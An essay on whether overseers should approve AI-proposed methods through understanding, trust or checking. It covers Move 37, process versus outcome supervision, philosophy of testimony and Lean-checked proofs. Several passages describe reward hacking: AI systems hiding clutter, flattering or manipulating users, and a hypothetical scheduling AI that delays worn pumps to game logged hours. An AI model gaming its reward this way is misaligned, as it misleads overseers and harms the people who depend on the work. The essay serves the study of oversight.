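# Approving methods found by AI: on understanding or on trust

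## Two reasons to approve a method nobody has used before

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes propose methods that no person has used before. A method is any procedure, strategy or plan for reaching a goal, such as a move in a board game or an order in which to carry out repairs. An overseer, who may be a person or a group, then has to decide whether the method should go ahead. Approval is the decision that it should.

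Some overseers approve a new method because they understand why it works. Others cannot explain it but rely on whoever recommends it, as a patient relies on a surgeon. Philosophers call this deference, and they wrote about it in work on testimony and expertise long before machines gave advice. The distinction now matters for training AI too, because developers use overseers' judgements of what a system did as the signal it learns from.

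### How an AI finds a method its makers do not know

Many of these discoveries come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, uses the example of a household robot that gains reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The designers decide what counts as success, and the program finds a method by trial and error. Since the reward is the same whether or not a person has ever used that method, the program can find one well outside human practice.

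The famous case comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned from games by human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reinforced the strategies that won, as the company's head, Hassabis (2026), recounts in *From games to biology and beyond*. In March 2016 it played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, a move that players learn from childhood to make only on the third or fourth line. Commentators thought it was a mistake. Google estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. About a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, and AlphaGo won.

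AlphaGo didn't need anyone's approval to play Move 37. A panel of professionals with a veto would probably have rejected it, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) say in *MONA* that a human overseer could not have predicted how good the move was. David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, says in an account reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that the move is now part of Go knowledge. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers more than 5.8 million decisions by professionals between 1950 and 2021 and reports a marked improvement after AlphaGo's victory, which greater novelty in human moves may partly explain. So a player in 2016 could have accepted Move 37 only because of AlphaGo's results, while a player today can accept it because she understands what the move does.

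### When a high reward means something has gone wrong

Go suits this kind of learning because its rules determine who has won. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the success of Move 37 to this. Most work has no such clear measure of success, and the reward designers choose only approximates what they want. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designers would not want if they understood it. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter may hide things under the table, and a chatbot that learns from users' ratings may tell users what they would like to hear.

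When a system trained on an imperfect reward finds a strategy that nobody can understand, the strategy may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that scored well because it led to situations the reward was never designed to cover. The two look the same to an overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that people cannot be relied on to tell which one they have, or even to notice that the question has come up.

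### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

One response is to change what the AI is rewarded for. Outcome-based supervision rewards an AI for its results, such as a correct answer or a lower bill. Process-based supervision rewards its steps according to how good someone judges them to be, without waiting for their results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, writes both as formulas. The outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. The process reward is the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, where each term is the score for one step, given the steps before it.

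Rewarding language models for single steps goes back mainly to two papers about mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used grade-school word problems to train one model to imitate full solutions written by people and another by rewarding only correct final answers. The models gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time after training on full solutions and 23.5% after training on answers. But among solutions with the right answer, human raters found a faulty step in 11.4% of those from the model that had imitated people and 19.8% of those from the model trained on answers. The raters often disagreed with each other, so the gap is less certain than the decimals suggest. In one example of faulty reasoning, the model trained on answers was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, and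 it reached the correct 12 after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

Uesato and colleagues also asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions that a model had written. They used those marks to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how a human would judge a step and so can replace the human during training. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did the same at OpenAI on a far larger scale, with about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Their labellers called each step positive, negative or neutral. The resulting reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 0.9 each score about 0.35, and one implausible step gives the whole solution a low score. When it chose among many candidate solutions, it picked one with the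 right answer for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent exam questions it did so for 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

Lightman and colleagues did not go on to train the problem-solving model with their step scores, so that result is about choosing between solutions. Uesato and colleagues did train a model this way, and found that it hardly mattered whether the reward model had learned from labelled steps or from final answers. Faulty steps appeared in 3.8% of correct solutions in the first case and 3.4% in the second. They think the reward model trained on answers had learned to recognise sound steps anyway, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that this is peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. In other fields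 an unwanted step can be what produces the good score, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

Later work has been less favourable to step-level rewards. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the team at the Chinese company DeepSeek concluded that the advantage of such reward models did not justify the extra computation in their large-scale training, though the models were good at picking the best of several responses. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a step-level reward model is itself a trained program with flaws, which an AI training against it can learn to exploit without reasoning any better. Lightman and colleagues had called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards sound reasoning, but it does so only to the extent that the judgements behind the scores are good.

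### Understanding, trust and checking

Suppose a water utility has a few hundred pumps, and its crew inspects them in the order they lie along the road. An AI proposes a different order, which looks haphazard on the map and comes without explanation but would save a fifth of the crew's hours. Three people at the utility have to give their view on the proposal, and all of them approve.

Ruth compares the list with the wiring plan and sees that pumps on the same power line fail together. The new order sends the crew to one pump on each line. The crew checks the line's other pumps immediately if the first is failing and otherwise leaves them for later. Ruth approves the new order by understanding, which means that an overseer approves a method because she grasps why it works and what it will do.

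Martin has not looked at the wiring plan. He approves it because the AI's last 40 proposals went well and he sees no reason to expect worse of this one. This is approval on trust, which an overseer gives because he relies on the source that recommends the method. The source can also be a person, as it would be if Martin had accepted the new order because Ruth vouched for it.

Joan ran the new order through a simulation of the network. The hours fell, the number of breakdowns didn't change, and the order met the standard she had set beforehand. She has no idea why. This is approval by checking. The method passed a test, which in other fields might be a formal proof, and nobody needs to understand why it works.

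Martin and Joan both rely on something having gone well, but Martin's 40 successes were with other methods. They are evidence about the pumps only because the same AI produced all the methods. Joan's simulation tests this method, and it would count for just as much if someone else had drawn up the list. Real approvals usually mix understanding and trust. Ruth trusts that the wiring plan is accurate, and Joan trusts whoever built the simulation.

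### Why the reason can matter when everyone is right

The reason for an approval matters later, because people go on acting on the approval after circumstances have changed. On the day of the decision, the crew drives the same route and the utility saves the same hours whichever of the three it listened to, and a manager might fairly say that the reasons are their own business.

If the utility rewires its network the next year so that neighbouring pumps no longer share a line, Ruth will know at once that the order no longer serves its purpose. Martin will see no reason to check it again, because the AI's record is as good as it was. Joan's simulation will keep passing the order until someone adds the new wiring to it. If the wiring stays the same but the supplier replaces the AI with a new version, Martin can no longer rely on the 40 successes, which belong to the old version, while Ruth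 and Joan can carry on as before.

The reasons also differ in which bad methods they would lead someone to approve. Suppose the utility had trained the AI by rewarding it for cutting the hours logged each quarter, and the AI had found a reward hack: an order that saves hours by leaving the most worn pumps until after the quarter ends. Martin approves it because the last 40 proposals went well. Joan approves it if her simulation covers only one quarter. Ruth looks for a reason why the order should work, and either finds none or discovers that it saves hours by putting off the most worn pumps.

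Ruth's way can still lead to mistakes. The pumps on a line may fail together because the utility bought them in the same year, in which case she would drop a good method after the rewiring. And if the saving had rested on a pattern too intricate for her to see, she would have turned down what Martin and Joan were ready to accept, just as an overseer who insisted on understanding would have forbidden Move 37.

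The reason for approving a method matters more when approval is used as a reward. Training rewards the AI many thousands of times for whatever earns the overseer's approval, so the AI can learn to exploit a weakness in the reasons for approving. Process-based supervision trains the AI on such approvals, and its definition does not specify what they should be based on. Uesato and colleagues mostly assume that they are based on understanding. They write that people who pick out good reasoning steps "need to understand the task", and they compare computer-chip design, where a developer could reward a layout for its power consumption and area but would need detailed expert knowledge to reward the designer's steps. Yet the same label can be given for either of two reasons, since, as they remark in passing, a person who scores a step might be judging the step itself or deferring to evaluations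 of its results.

The mathematics experiments could not separate these possibilities. Uesato and colleagues' annotators could see a correct worked solution. Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer, partly to help them clear up their own misunderstandings. When an annotator approves a step with the answer in view, she may have followed the step, or she may have noticed that it was leading to a number she already knew was right. School mathematics is easy enough that these two grounds for approval seldom conflict. Lightman and colleagues write of "a process endorsed by humans" without saying what the endorsement has to rest on.

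Process-based supervision could require overseers to understand a method before approving it, or let them approve it on trust or after checking it. If they must understand it, training can't reward any method that people can't follow, and a system trained this way would have little reason to play a move like Move 37 until it could explain the move to someone. If trust or checking is enough, overseers could reward stranger and perhaps better methods, but Martin's and Joan's reasons would also have allowed work on the worn pumps to be delayed. MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' training method, depends directly on which kind of approval is required, because all of the AI's foresight comes from the overseer's approval.

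## Approval by understanding: what an overseer must be able to do

Ruth could tell Martin in one sentence that the new order works because pumps on the same power line fail together. If he believes her, he can repeat that reason to anyone who asks. He may still have no idea how sharing a line could make pumps fail together, or what that has to do with the order in which a crew visits them. In philosophers' terms, Martin knows that the wiring is the reason, but he doesn't understand why the order works.

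The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives a well-known example of the difference between knowing why something happened and understanding why. A man's house has burned down because of faulty wiring, and he tells his young son so. The boy now knows the cause but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that ordinary speech separates knowing from understanding this neatly, since someone in the boy's position could just as naturally say that he knows faulty wiring was the cause but doesn't really know why the house burned down. Hazlett may be right about ordinary speech, but an approval depends less on what we call the overseer's state than on what the overseer can do with the explanation they were given. Philosophers have been more definite about that ability.

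### Six abilities

Alison Hills holds that a person who understands why something is so has the link between the reason and the conclusion under her control. *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2015) quotes her list of the six abilities this involves. The table applies them to the pumps and to Peter, a new supervisor who has listened to Ruth explain the order for ten minutes. It also uses a second district, where pumps fail together because they draw from the same sandy well.

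| Ability on Hills's list | What it means for the pumps | Can Peter do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow Ruth's account of the wiring | Yes |
| Explain it in one's own words | Tell the crew why they now skip some pumps | Yes |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Work out that one visit per line saves hours, given that pumps on a line fail together | Yes |
| Do the same for a similar case | Work out that one visit per well saves hours in the second district | No, he still groups the pumps by power line |
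| Give the right reason for the conclusion | Say why the new order saves hours | Yes, because Ruth told him |
| Do the same for a similar case | Say why an order that looks haphazard saves hours in the second district | No |

Peter and Ruth give the same verdict on the original order, and Peter's approval is already worth more than Martin's, because Peter would see that the case for the order no longer held if someone showed him that pumps on a line do not fail together. But he misjudges the order the AI proposes for the second district. He notices that it sends the crew to several pumps on one power line, decides that the AI has made a mistake, and rejects a good method, though he can clearly explain why. If the AI had wrongly proposed one visit per power line there, he would have approved it.

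An AI that keeps proposing methods gives its overseer a new case each time, so Peter will most need the two abilities he lacks. Being able to find the right reason unaided also matters when a proposal comes without an explanation, as the pump order did. Ruth had to work out the reason from the list and the wiring plan.

Other philosophers tie understanding to reasoning about how things could be different. Grimm, whom Boyd also quotes, describes grasping how a system works as being able to anticipate how one part would behave if another were different. In *Explanation, understanding, and control*, Smith (2014) holds that a person who understands why something happens can use the explanation to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions. By either standard, Ruth understands the order if she can say in advance what the crew should do after the network is rewired.

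### Simplifications that are true enough

Hills's list concerns one fact and the reason for it. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, defines understanding a whole topic as endorsing, on reflection, "a systematic, interconnected network of epistemic commitments". The network has to rest on fact, respond to evidence, and let the person draw non-trivial conclusions, argue and perhaps act. Its parts must also be in "reflective equilibrium", which roughly means that the person has adjusted them to one another until they no longer conflict. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) build on her definition in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which presents a method for people who decide whether to deploy AI systems. They ask whether such a person can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise.

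Ruth's network includes the wiring plan, the repair log, the crew's routine and what she knows about motors. Elgin's definition requires more than a good sentence about power lines. If the log showed pumps on one line failing months apart, she would have to give up part of that network.

Elgin and Hills disagree about whether understanding requires truth. Hills writes that someone can understand why something is so only if it is so and they grasp the reasons why. Elgin calls understanding "non-factive" because some of the commitments in the network may be false. Scientists use models they know to be inaccurate. In *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) calls these models felicitous falsehoods and argues that they are true enough for the purposes they serve.

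Elgin's later paper *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) uses the gas law pV = nRT as one example. The law relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). It treats the molecules as though they did not attract each other, which physicists know is false. More exact equations exist, and one of them can take on further terms without limit. Physicists keep the simple law because at low pressure the attraction makes no difference that matters and the extra terms would only distract. Elgin thinks the inaccuracy can also help. Physicists leave out gravity when they model a stream of water at the point where it breaks into drops, and the model still gives the right shape. Someone who had calculated every force in full would not be in a position to see that gravity is irrelevant there, or that different liquids break in the same way.

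Ruth's explanation contains a falsehood of this kind, because pumps on one line do not always fail together. Suppose the log shows that when one of them is failing, the rest are failing too in nine cases out of ten. Her explanation is then true enough for deciding which pumps to visit, but it would be a poor guide for an engineer deciding whether a hospital can rely on one particular pump. Elgin's own example is a model that treats car buyers as perfectly rational. It may explain how sales move overall, but it is useless to a psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars.

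Her critics would say that the falsehoods are not part of the understanding. One reply, *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, argues that they have only instrumental value, meaning that they help people reach scientific understanding but do not provide it. An overseer does not need to settle this dispute, because on both views a simplification is acceptable only if it omits nothing that the overseer's decision depends on.

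If Elgin is right, an overseer who asks an AI to explain its method should not ask for a complete record of the computation, which could hide the pattern that a shorter account would bring out. But whoever shortens the account also decides which details make a difference. The AI could write that its pump order skips pumps that are probably healthy. That might be true enough to explain the hours saved, but it leaves out that the crew will reach the most worn pumps only after the quarter ends.

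### Why it works, what else it will do, and why the AI proposed it

Ruth could fully understand why the order saves hours and still not know what else it will do. Under the old routine, someone checked the seals on every pump. Under the new one, a pump on a healthy line may wait much longer for a visit, though its seals wear out with use regardless of the power supply. Joan's simulation would not show the leaks either, because a leaking seal is not a breakdown.

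Elgin gives a scientific parallel. Biologists describe the rise and fall of predators and their prey with a pair of equations that apply to cheetahs and gazelles, to fish, and even to predatory lenders and needy borrowers. The equations apply to all of these because they leave out how any particular species reproduces. A biologist can therefore use them to understand why the numbers rise and fall without learning how the animals breed.

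An overseer could also go on asking indefinitely what else a method will do. Elgin remarks that one can draw conclusions from a model forever; the gas law, for instance, implies that a gas is not a giraffe. The overseer therefore has to choose which further effects are worth looking for. Her knowledge of the utility, such as the fact that seals leak, will help her more with this choice than her understanding of why the order saves hours.

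Why the AI proposed the order is a separate question. Hazlett points out that a historian who knows how the Comanche held power could understand how they were able to dominate the Great Plains without knowing their motive for seeking dominance. He counts this as a partial understanding of their dominance. "Motive" may be the wrong word for an AI, but one can still ask what in its training led it to this order rather than another. The wiring doesn't explain that. The AI may have learned the pattern of failures from the repair log. Or the utility may have rewarded it whenever the logged hours fell, whatever the reason, and orders like this one happened to score well.

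### A good argument from a proposer with unknown aims

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whoever wrote it. But as Hazlett explains, a hearer who takes a speaker's word for something has to assess the speaker's credibility, which consists of reliability and sincerity. If the AI's supplier turned out to have faked the results of the 40 earlier proposals, Martin would lose his reason for approving the order, but Ruth would still have hers.

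This protects her only as far as she can check the premises without the AI. If she had asked the AI to summarise the repair log, she would be relying on the AI's summary for the claim that pumps on a line fail together, and her approval would rest partly on trust.

Ruth can confirm the premises of her argument and still not know why the AI chose these particular pumps. Suppose the utility has 40 power lines with six pumps on each. There are 6⁴⁰ ways to choose one pump per line, more than 10³¹, and Ruth's argument supports all of them equally. The AI's choice may simply give the shortest drive. But if the utility rewarded the AI for low logged hours, repairs included, the choice that earns the most reward is the pump on each line that is least likely to show a fault, because a crew that finds nothing wrong logs no repair time.

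Ruth's premise holds nine times out of ten, and an AI with that reward would do best by steering the crew towards the tenth case. Elgin allows economists to treat car buyers as rational because the buyers' quirks cancel out across the market. The exceptions to Ruth's rule would also do little harm if someone picked the pumps without regard to them, but they do a lot of harm if the choice favours them. So a simplification can be true enough for an order drawn up at random but not for one that an AI found by pursuing a reward. Ruth doesn't have to throw out her argument when she learns what the AI was pursuing, but she may have to look again at what it leaves out.

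Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, also distinguish AI's accuracy from its goals. They assume that AI will be more accurate than human researchers at the core tasks of science, but say this would not guarantee that it pursues human ends. They conclude that people need a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked, and that this will require humans who understand until a check exists that works without them.

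### Whether being told can make someone understand

An AI could write out Ruth's explanation and send it to the overseer with the order. Philosophers disagree about whether testimony, their word for learning something by being told, would be enough for the overseer to understand the order.

Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2008 that understanding cannot pass from one person to another as knowledge can. A good teacher can at best recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it, because the student has to do the mental work. Hills similarly argues that testimony can justify a belief but is not usually a good way to gain understanding. This is easy to see if understanding consists of abilities. *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (Malfatti 2019), which goes on to defend testimony, gives the example of a football player who listens to every word of advice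 about penalties and trusts it blindly, but still won't learn to score while he sits on the bench.

Boyd accepts that nobody can hand over a grasp of something. But he argues that nobody can form another person's beliefs either, and people still gain knowledge by being told. Some things are so easy to understand that a person grasps them while taking in the words. His example is the video game Pong, where "move the paddle to hit the square" is enough. Other things are easy only for people who already know something related. An experienced boxer may understand how to beat a left-hander as soon as someone tells her to do what she always does but counter the left instead of the right, because she can fit this into connections she already grasps. A beginner would have to spar with a left-hander. Boyd thinks nobody could come to understand a whole subject such as quantum mechanics from a single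 conversation.

Hazlett disputes a common reason for doubting that understanding can be passed on, namely that understanding is an achievement and believing what one is told is not. A person who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing the last scrap understands what happened without achieving anything. And believing an expert can be hard work, since the hearer has to have the right concepts, interpret what the expert means and judge whether to rely on her.

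Much of this dispute is about whether the speaker or the hearer deserves the credit, which matters little for an approval. Both sides agree that the hearer has to end up understanding. Zagzebski would add that the hearer has to work for it, and Boyd that the work is sometimes no more than following the sentence. So the same explanation from an AI can give one overseer understanding and leave another with trust. Ruth may need only the words "pumps on a line fail together". Peter needed ten minutes and still understood only part of it, and Martin could accept every word and understand no more than the boy in the burned house. An AI's having explained its method therefore doesn't show whether the overseer approved it on understanding or on trust. To find out, someone would have to put a similar case to the overseer, as the second district did for Peter.

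### Learning from a speaker who doesn't understand

Malfatti argues that a speaker can give others understanding of something she does not understand herself. If she is right, an AI might be able to give an overseer understanding of a method that it does not itself understand. In her example, a principal asks Lilith, a science teacher, to teach a seminar on climate change. Lilith masters the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She knows what the theory of man-made warming claims and how its claims connect, and she can use it to predict and explain. On a school trip to the Alps, she could point to a glacier and work out when the ice will be gone if emissions do not fall. But she privately believes that the warming is natural.

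Malfatti concludes that Lilith understands the theory but not climate change itself. Philosophers who think that understanding requires truth would say this is because she has false beliefs about why temperatures are rising. Others can say that she keeps her own view although she can't answer a better-supported one. Her students have neither problem. They hear only what she tells them, assume that she believes it, and ask questions until it makes sense, so they come to understand climate change even though she doesn't.

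If Malfatti is right, an overseer can learn from an AI's explanation of its method without first settling whether the AI understands the method or whether the explanation reflects how the AI found it. But Malfatti's example also shows how much the students take on trust. They have no access to Lilith's mind, and they believe the theory because they regard her as an authority. They were lucky that Lilith thought it her duty to teach the view of most scientists. If she had taught her own theory with equal skill, they might have learned to reason with it just as fluently.

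The understanding in Lilith's classroom also came from people, the scientists whose reports she read. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives a similar example, in which a creationist teaches evolution. Its critics say that a speaker can pass on knowledge she lacks only because someone earlier in the chain had it. When an AI finds a new method by trial and error, there may be no such person. Ruth can still treat its explanation as a suggestion and compare it with the wiring plan and the log, neither of which came from the AI. She then understands because of that comparison, so it doesn't matter much whether the AI's words passed on the understanding or only prompted it.

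### How much understanding is enough

Understanding comes in degrees. Boyd describes a large grey area between novice and expert, and Heidari and Mohseni call understanding an ideal that the scientific community pursues but never fully attains. They divide it into comprehension (the ability to explain a claim, its methods and its limits), critical assessment (the ability to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it), and retention of the skills that both require. In their view, comprehending what an AI has found will often remain feasible, and over-reliance on AI is more likely to weaken the other two. Peter, for example, can explain the order to the crew, but he could not have challenged it.

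An overseer may also understand a method well enough to predict its effects after some changes but not others. Ruth may be able to predict what the order will do if the utility rewires the network, but have no idea what it will do if the utility replaces the motors with a type that tolerates power cuts. It would be sensible for her to approve the order while the motors stay the same and review it when they change.

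Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can depend on luck. Suppose Ruth took the one current wiring plan from a drawer full of outdated ones without looking at the date. Many philosophers would deny that she knows how the pumps are wired, since she could so easily have been wrong. Boyd reports that some of them, including Pritchard and Grimm, would still allow that she understands. Her luck does no harm for this order, but an overseer whose approvals train an AI would be relying on such luck thousands of times, and would probably sometimes be wrong.

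### Grasping a false explanation

Peter's explanation was true, though he couldn't go beyond it, but Ruth's could be false. If the pumps on a line fail together because the utility bought them in the same year, the order still works even though Ruth believes the power supply is the cause. She can explain her belief to others, draw conclusions from it and answer questions about similar cases without contradicting herself.

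Malfatti distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding what the theory is about. A person can master the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, which chemists once believed, without understanding combustion. Similarly, Ruth understands a theory about pumps, but on Hills's account she does not understand why the order works, because the wiring isn't the reason. Her approval was correct, but it was not approval by understanding, though she would say it was.

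Elgin's tolerance of falsehoods doesn't cover Ruth's case. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell modelled the electromagnetic field as a set of rotating vortices separated by tiny idle wheels, but Elgin stresses that he never supposed the field contained any wheels. He knew which parts of the model to leave behind. Ruth doesn't know that the wiring is a part of her explanation she should leave behind, so she will carry it over to the next question. If she responds to a rewiring by ordering one visit to each new line, the crew will skip old pumps because a new one on the same line was running well.

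Ruth could have caught the mistake by looking for a rival explanation. Kareem Khalifa, another philosopher Boyd quotes, describes grasping as a reliable way of evaluating explanations. A person compares several possible explanations with the evidence and picks out the actual one by a method that could not easily have led her to a false belief. Ruth took the first explanation that fitted. If she had thought of age, she could have searched the log for lines with pumps of different ages, or for pumps of the same age on different lines, and seen which ones failed together. If the utility had never mixed the ages, the log would fit both explanations, and she would have to rewire a few pumps and wait. She would then also find out whether the order went on saving hours in the rewired part of the network, even if both of her explanations were wrong.

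## Approval by checking: proofs and tests that nobody grasps

A successful trial on a few rewired pumps would give the utility a reason, independent of Ruth's explanation and the AI's record, to keep the order. Joan had this kind of reason when the order passed her simulation. Mathematicians can have a stricter version of it, because a computer can check a proof that no person follows. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what such a check is worth.

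### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program in which people write mathematics so exactly that a computer can check every step. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines a whole number n as even if n = r + r for some whole number r. She then states the theorem that for all m and n, if m and n are even, m + n is even. To prove it, she uses the definition to write m as a + a and n as b + b. She then shows from the ordinary rules of addition that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b), so m + n is the double of a + b.

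Lean turns the proof into one long expression built from definitions, axioms, earlier theorems and a few rules of logic, such as the rule that "P" and "P implies Q" together give "Q". A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks that each rule applies where the author used it and that the whole expression proves the stated theorem. If she had offered a × b instead, the proof would fail. With m = 2 and n = 4, a × b is 2, and twice that is 4, but m + n is 6.

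The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor or an AI wrote it, and a formal proof holds in every case its theorem covers, so the author's aims don't matter. They did matter for Ruth, because her premise held nine times out of ten and the AI could steer towards the tenth case.

### What people still have to read and trust

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains that a mathematician who receives a formal proof needs to understand only the technical terms in the theorem's statement. Reading that statement is essential. If the theorem about even numbers had allowed n and r to be fractions, 3 would be even, because 3 = 1.5 + 1.5, and so would every other number. Lean would still accept the theorem, but it would be trivial.

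Reading the formal statement can be far less work than reading the proof. One of the results that OpenAI published in October 2026 concerns the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, and its written proof is 199 pages long. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for rigging the statement. A definition that an AI wrote specially would need much closer reading.

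The reader also has to trust the kernel, which could contain a bug, and the computer that runs it. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel can reduce that risk. Lean lets authors add their own axioms, or write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so someone has to confirm that the finished proof contains neither.

The remaining risk is that translation changes the argument. Mathematicians write their arguments in ordinary language, and AI systems now translate these into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true claim with a false proof. The claim was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. Asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT found the right factors and returned a different proof,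 which Lean accepted. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the written proof would have believed a false explanation.

Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in a much more prominent case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that purports to show that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. One lemma in OpenAI's paper requires four extra derivatives of a certain function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves less. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem would then still hold,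 but people read the paper to learn why it holds, and Lean has not checked the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general. Their result covers all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare nine lines of Lean with the problem she had in mind.

### The four colour theorem

The dispute over unread proofs began with the four colour theorem, under which four colours are enough for any map on a flat sheet if neighbouring countries must differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

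In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. Then they showed that it could contain none of them, because one could replace the arrangement with something smaller, colour the resulting map with four colours and use that colouring to colour the original with four. So no such map exists. They worked out the list largely by hand, but the computer needed more than a thousand hours to check the arrangements, and nobody could repeat that on paper.

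The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that anyone who accepted this as a theorem had changed what "proof" means. Traditionally a proof had to be surveyable, meaning a mathematician could go through it from beginning to end. Nobody had gone through the computer's part. Mathematicians believed it because they believed the machine was reliable, and their evidence for that came from experience, like the evidence that a telescope works. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who come to accept a result because a genius named Simon says so. He thought that an appeal to the computer had the same form, though we have better evidence that computers are reliable. If he was right, Joan's approval is much the same as Martin's.

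Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, Appel and Haken had introduced a new way of checking proofs without changing the idea of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added the same year that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, and therefore on the belief that whoever did them made no mistakes. Kempe's proof supports them. It was fully surveyable, yet the people who surveyed it missed the error for eleven years.

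In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a proof of the whole theorem in Coq, another proof assistant. Readers no longer had to trust programs written for this one problem, or the long part that Appel and Haken had done by hand. They still had to trust Coq's kernel, but people use the same kernel for many unrelated proofs and have had many chances to find faults in it. Unlike Simon's colleagues, who have only his word, anyone who doubts Gonthier can run the proof again or write another kernel to check it.

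The topologist and Fields Medalist William Thurston thought that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he took it as a sign that people want to understand a proof as well as know that its conclusion is true. Early in his own career, he had quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but had done little to help others understand his thinking. Within a few years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field.

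Someone who only wants to colour a flat map can do without the understanding that Thurston had in mind, but she would need it as soon as the problem changed. A map on the surface of a doughnut can require seven colours, and she couldn't learn that from a computer's check of a thousand flat arrangements.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems to try, and the model largely wrote the manuscripts. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

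Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, by the repository's own count, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Lean's kernel had checked these proofs but, as Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

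The other manuscripts had no formal proof. Within about a day, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised fourteen more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. All three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the error, while Scientific American credits outside experts. Other results could fail in the same way. One, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the release that nobody had confirmed.

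Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but expected some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven notable and only one formally verified.

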